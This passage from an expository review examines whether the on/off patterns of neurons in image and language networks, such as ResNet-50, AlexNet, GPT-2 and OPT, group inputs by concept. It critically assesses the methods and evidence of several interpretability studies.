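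| Pug and bald eagle | 100 |
| Pug and moving van | 200 |

Joining codes less than 75 bits apart would produce a group of dogs, and raising the threshold to 150 bits would produce a group of animals. If each of the 300 neurons instead responded to a random half of the classes, any two classes would be about 150 bits apart, so the codes would group perfectly by class but not by any broader concept.

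### Fish, snakes and cats in ResNet-50

Jamil and colleagues tested broader groups with the same 1,000 selected bits and Fiedler split they had used on pairs of classes. They combined tench and goldfish into fish, thunder snakes and ringneck snakes into snakes, and Persian and Egyptian cats into cats. ResNet-50 had learned all six as separate classes. Each test used 200 images, 50 from each of four classes.

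| ReLU layer | Fish and snakes | Fish and cats |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.5% | 98% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 17 | 99% | 99.5% |

In the last layer, only two images were in the wrong group in the first test and one in the second. Jamil and colleagues conclude that the codes capture features shared by the classes in each broader group.

The selection of bits weakens this conclusion. The first test used the 1,000 bits, out of 100,352 in each of these layers, that best distinguished fish from snakes in labelled training images. Suppose each neuron were on for all images of a random half of the classes, so that the layer had no broader grouping. One neuron in eight would still be on for both kinds of fish and neither kind of snake, or the reverse. The 1,000 bits could then be chosen from about 12,500 that separate fish from snakes perfectly. The same selection method would work equally well for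 separating tench and thunder snakes from goldfish and ringneck snakes. High accuracy on the natural grouping is evidence of a shared concept only if accuracy is lower on such mismatched groupings, and the paper does not include any.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, looked through ImageNet's training photographs of tench and found that almost all show people holding the fish. A bit that is on for tench might therefore respond to people. Such a bit could easily separate tench from thunder snakes in the two-class test, but it would help less with the broader groups if few goldfish photographs show people, because a good fish bit has to be on for goldfish too.

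The split was slightly less accurate for the two snakes, and Jamil and colleagues suggest that bits may be too coarse to capture the fine differences between them. But the split separated tench and goldfish, which are both fish, about as well as it separated unrelated animals. The snakes may look more alike than the fish do, or the network may distinguish them poorly. Running the same split on the real-valued activations would show whether the lower accuracy comes from using bits.

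### Neurons that divide a thousand classes

Wu and colleagues did not have to choose a few classes in advance. In 2015 they measured the firing rate of each of the 4,096 neurons in AlexNet's last hidden layer for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used one of the networks that they had trained with a near-step activation function instead of ReLUs. Each neuron computed

f(z) = min(max(kz + 0.5, 0), 1),

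which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. Training pushed the slope k upwards until almost every output was 0 or 1, and a step function then replaced the rectifier. The network with a binary last hidden layer had an accuracy of 56.13 per cent, about half a point below the ordinary one.

Some neurons were on for every image of certain classes and off for every image of certain others. One such neuron separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Wu and colleagues show two more neurons that separated some classes from others just as clearly, but the classes had no obvious connection in meaning.

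To see what such neurons responded to, they took one random image from each of several classes, divided it into segments, and removed segments one at a time until the neuron's bit flipped. This left roughly the part of the image that had kept the bit from flipping. One neuron turned on for wing-like shapes, including butterfly and goose wings but also parts of mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. Other neurons responded to dogs, car wheels, square shapes or rough textures. A neuron can therefore be consistent across many classes because they share a shape, even if the classes are unrelated in meaning.

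Wu and colleagues write that a neuron's firing usually has a meaningful interpretation, but their figures cover only a handful of the 4,096 neurons, and they don't report how many neurons can be interpreted. Having a few neurons that fire for animals also doesn't guarantee that the codes of animals are close overall, since the Hamming distance counts all the other neurons too.

Their table is enough to check this, because the firing rates determine the distance between the centres of any two classes' codes. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, so one could compare this distance with the distance in WordNet for all 499,500 pairs of classes. The comparison would not rely on selected bits or examples. The answer might still differ for ordinary ReLUs, because Wu and colleagues found that their method learned quite different codes. In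 their network, 42 per cent of the bits were on, about twice the share that Agrawal and colleagues measured in the same layer of an ordinary AlexNet.

### Clusters of images found without labels

Bäuerle and colleagues searched for concepts by clustering images according to a layer's real-valued activations. They averaged each channel over positions, divided it by its largest absolute value so that no channel dominated, and measured the Euclidean distance between images. They clustered the images with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points out. They then followed particular images from one layer to the next.

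| Network | Earlier cluster | Later cluster | Cluster in the prediction layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Animals | Animal heads | Dogs |
| ResNet-50 | Objects in nature | Vehicles | Moving vans |
| Inception V3 | Uniform backgrounds | Blue birds | Indigo buntings |

Most of the cluster names come from an informal study in which eight machine-learning practitioners gave short titles to unlabelled groups of images and largely agreed.

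Some concepts are narrower than a class. In the first layer of a small MNIST network, left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s formed three separate clusters. Such subdivisions could split a class's codes into several clumps.

The sequences in the table are selected examples that each follow a few images, so they do not show that the clusters are nested. Many of the images grouped with the moving van under "objects in nature" may never be grouped with the vehicles. Clusters also differed between networks. Bäuerle and colleagues could not find the blue-bird cluster in ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of ResNet-50.

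For ReLU layers, the channel averages mix on/off states with activation sizes. A channel that is on at 10 per cent of positions with an activation of 9 has the same average, 0.9, as one that is on at 90 per cent of positions with an activation of 1. The channel fractions used by Yahiaoui and colleagues would distinguish these cases, and clustering them would show how much of the sequence from broad to narrow concepts remains when activation sizes are ignored. Bäuerle and colleagues also found fewer clusters when they kept every position separate. Clustering full position-by-position codes might miss concepts in the same way.

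Black and colleagues also built their image clusters from real-valued activations. In one branch of a middle layer of InceptionV1, they found groups that corresponded to specific types of animal. They used true ReLU codes in a separate test on the same network.

### Do codes separate classes more than distance predicts?

Images of different classes usually have activations that are farther apart, so their codes would differ in more bits even if the network placed its switching boundaries at random. Black and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the Euclidean distance between their activations, which they call the density of boundaries. For example, the density is 20 bits per unit for two images of one class that are 50 units apart and differ in 1,000 bits, and 21 for two images of different classes that are 60 units apart and differ in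 1,260 bits.

In trained InceptionV1, density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but far too large to be chance, and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not have lower density within classes. The measure may understate the effect, because two codes cannot differ in more bits than they have. The number of differing bits therefore levels off as activations move apart, which lowers the density for distant pairs.

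Black and colleagues measured Euclidean distance at the input to a layer, but their codes covered that layer and all later layers. Some of the extra differing bits between classes could come from the later layers, which have separated the classes further, so the comparison does not show that a layer's bits separate classes better than its activation sizes do.

They also expected the predicted class to change mainly where boundaries are dense, but the results were mixed. Along smooth paths between the activations of two images, boundaries were somewhat denser where the prediction kept changing, but the trend was weak. When they multiplied one image's activations by larger and larger numbers, the prediction often changed in places with few boundaries. At one point it changed from cougar to cheetah, a related class. Large activations can change the class scores a lot without many neurons switching.

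### Activation functions with no off state

Most evidence on text comes from language models, and many of these use smooth activation functions. Two common ones are

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU is also known as Swish.

| Pre-activation z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
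| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

A GELU or SiLU neuron outputs exactly zero only when its pre-activation z is zero, so unlike a ReLU neuron, it still affects the next layer when z is negative. At z = −0.5, its output is about half as large as at z = 0.5, with the opposite sign.

With GELU, one can still record whether z is positive. For a single layer, these signs confine the incoming activations to the same kind of region as a ReLU code does, because the boundary z = 0 does not depend on the activation function. But a GELU layer does not apply one affine map throughout the region. ReLU multiplies z by a bit, which is 1 at both z = 0.5 and z = 3, whereas GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), which is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and 0.999 at z = 3.

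Black and colleagues cite a theory by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) that replaces the bit with a probability. The layer's affine map at a given input is then a mixture of the maps for all possible codes, weighted by their probabilities. These soft codes change only slightly when z crosses zero by a small amount. If z moves from −0.1 to 0.1, a hard bit flips from 0 to 1, but Φ(z) rises only from 0.46 to 0.54.

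Researchers who study language models have still treated each neuron as either active or inactive. Some count a neuron as active if its activation exceeds a fixed or fitted threshold, and others count only the neurons with the largest activations. Results from one method may not hold for another.

### Words and phrases in GPT-2

Black and colleagues took tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and clustered them by their codes in GPT-2 small. In early layers, some clusters held variants of a word, such as "http" and "https". Clusters in later layers could be more abstract, and one held different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

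They also joined codes from several layers. One cluster from the last three of the model's twelve layers contained references to figures and tables, and one from the last four contained decimal points in numbers. A cluster from the last five contained phrases about spans of time, such as "three years later" and "months ago".

The medical terms are more convincing evidence of grouping by concept than the decimal points, because they are different words for similar things. The decimal points are all the same character, and a Transformer starts from a fixed vector for each token, so identical tokens are more likely to get similar codes whatever their meaning. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by reading examples, and they do not report how many code clusters had a single clear meaning or how often the clusters just collected copies of one token.

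Clustering the real-valued activations gave similar kinds of groups, including strings of DNA and particular emotional states. Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from the activations of layer 4 and compared them with clusters of codes from that layer. The tokens whose activations pointed most strongly along each direction mostly shared one meaning. Methods that use activation sizes can therefore find the concepts in the codes too. Black and colleagues were unsure whether working with codes is worth the extra complexity.

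### News topics and strongly active neurons

Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024), in *CoreInfer*, tried to speed up language models by running only the neurons needed for a given sentence. For each token in the sentence, they took the positively activated neurons and kept the 40 per cent with the largest activations. They then chose the neurons kept for the most tokens as the sentence's core neurons.

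Core neurons differ from an activation code because two tokens can have the same code but no core neurons in common. For example, activations of (9, 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 2, 9, 6, 0) both give the code 111110, but the core neurons are 1 and 2 for the first token and 4 and 5 for the second.

Wang and colleagues computed core neurons for sentences from AG News, a set of news items on business, sport, world affairs and science. They used OPT-6.7b, a language model with ReLU neurons. On t-SNE maps, sentences on the same topic clustered together, more clearly in deeper layers. The main text describes this clustering in every layer, but the appendix excludes the first three. OPT learned to predict the next token, so the topics were not its training labels. The paper does not report distances within or between topics for these sentences.

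It does give correlations for STS-B and SICK, two collections of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Wang and colleagues scored each pair by dividing the number of core neurons the sentences shared by the number that were core for either sentence.

| Model | Activation function | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | ReLU | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| OPT-13b | ReLU | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| OPT-30b | ReLU | 0.53 | 0.45 |
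| LLaMA2-7b | SiLU | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | SiLU | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The correlations are moderate, and they are highest in the two models whose neurons have no exact off state. This suggests that overlap among strongly active neurons can track meaning without a ReLU. LLaMA and OPT differ in much more than their activation functions, so the higher correlations don't show that SiLU is better for grouping.

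Shared words could account for part of this. Two reports on a football match both contain words like "team" and "goal", which activate some of the same neurons in any context. The table does not include the correlation between the human ratings and plain word overlap, which would be a useful comparison.

Wang and colleagues also report that core neurons become more stable as a text grows longer. Adding eight tokens to a text of 256 changed only 3 per cent of the core neurons, and adding 64 changed 6 per cent. They link this to the text's stable meaning, but the small size of the additions explains some of it. Eight tokens make up only 3 per cent of the longer text, so whatever their meaning, they can hardly alter which neurons appear most often.

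Their speed tests provide a different kind of evidence because the tests restrict which neurons the model can use. For short inputs, they compared core neurons chosen from the input alone with the core neurons that were most frequent in a group of similar inputs. The table gives OPT-6.7b's scores on tasks without worked examples in the prompt. The first row is scored by exact answers, and the other two by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

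| Task | All neurons | Core neurons of the input | Core neurons of similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 21.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| German to English | 28.7 | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| Romanian to English | 29.0 | 3.36 | 27.8 |

Neurons from similar inputs preserved nearly all of the performance, so related texts evidently rely on many of the same neurons. But unrelated texts might share them too, since Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that found a small set of "hot" neurons is active for a large share of inputs. If the hottest neurons overall did as well as those from similar inputs, the scores would be weak evidence that the overlap depends on meaning.

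Because OPT uses ReLUs, keeping all of each token's positive neurons instead of 40 per cent would give the token's activation code, meaning exactly which neurons are on. One could then compare the Hamming distances between codes within and between news topics. Wang and colleagues describe results only for the strongest neurons. Pérez-Corral and colleagues read full ReLU codes from Transformers, but they did so to follow how the codes change during training.

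### Is zero the right threshold for text?

An older study of ReLU text classifiers suggests that zero may be a poor cutoff. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained small networks to label reviews as positive or negative. Each filter scores every run of two, three or four words. The network keeps each filter's highest score in the review, applies a ReLU and passes the result to the output layer.

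A neuron of this kind is on if at least one phrase in the review scores above zero. If each phrase independently had a 5 per cent chance of scoring above zero, the neuron would be on for 99.4 per cent of 100-phrase reviews, and we could learn almost nothing about a review from the neuron's bit.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore fitted a separate threshold to each filter. They chose the lowest value above which at least 75 per cent of the network's predictions matched the class that the filter supports. Setting everything below these thresholds to zero removed about 44 per cent of the values that had reached the output layer. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99 per cent of the values. Accuracy on film reviews still rose slightly, so many neurons with outputs above zero had evidently contributed nothing useful.

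Even with a well-chosen threshold, a bit can respond to more than one concept. Jacovi and colleagues found that a single filter often detects several unrelated families of phrases. Two reviews can therefore activate the same neuron for different reasons, and only the other bits in the code can distinguish them.

Newer work on language models builds the threshold into the activation function. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the set of features that a sentence activates in Gemma-3-27B with the sets activated by paraphrases and by unrelated sentences of similar length. These features, which are not the model's own neurons, pass through a JumpReLU. This function outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, so each feature has an exact off state. At one middle layer, the median value of active features was 518, and only 5 per cent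 were below 319.

The paper takes these large values as a sign that active features are not just noise near the threshold. But a JumpReLU with a threshold of 300 never outputs a positive number below 300, so even a feature that barely turned on would look strong. Each feature's distance above its own threshold would be more informative. The same sentences and paraphrases would also work for testing ReLU codes, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning while changing many of the words.
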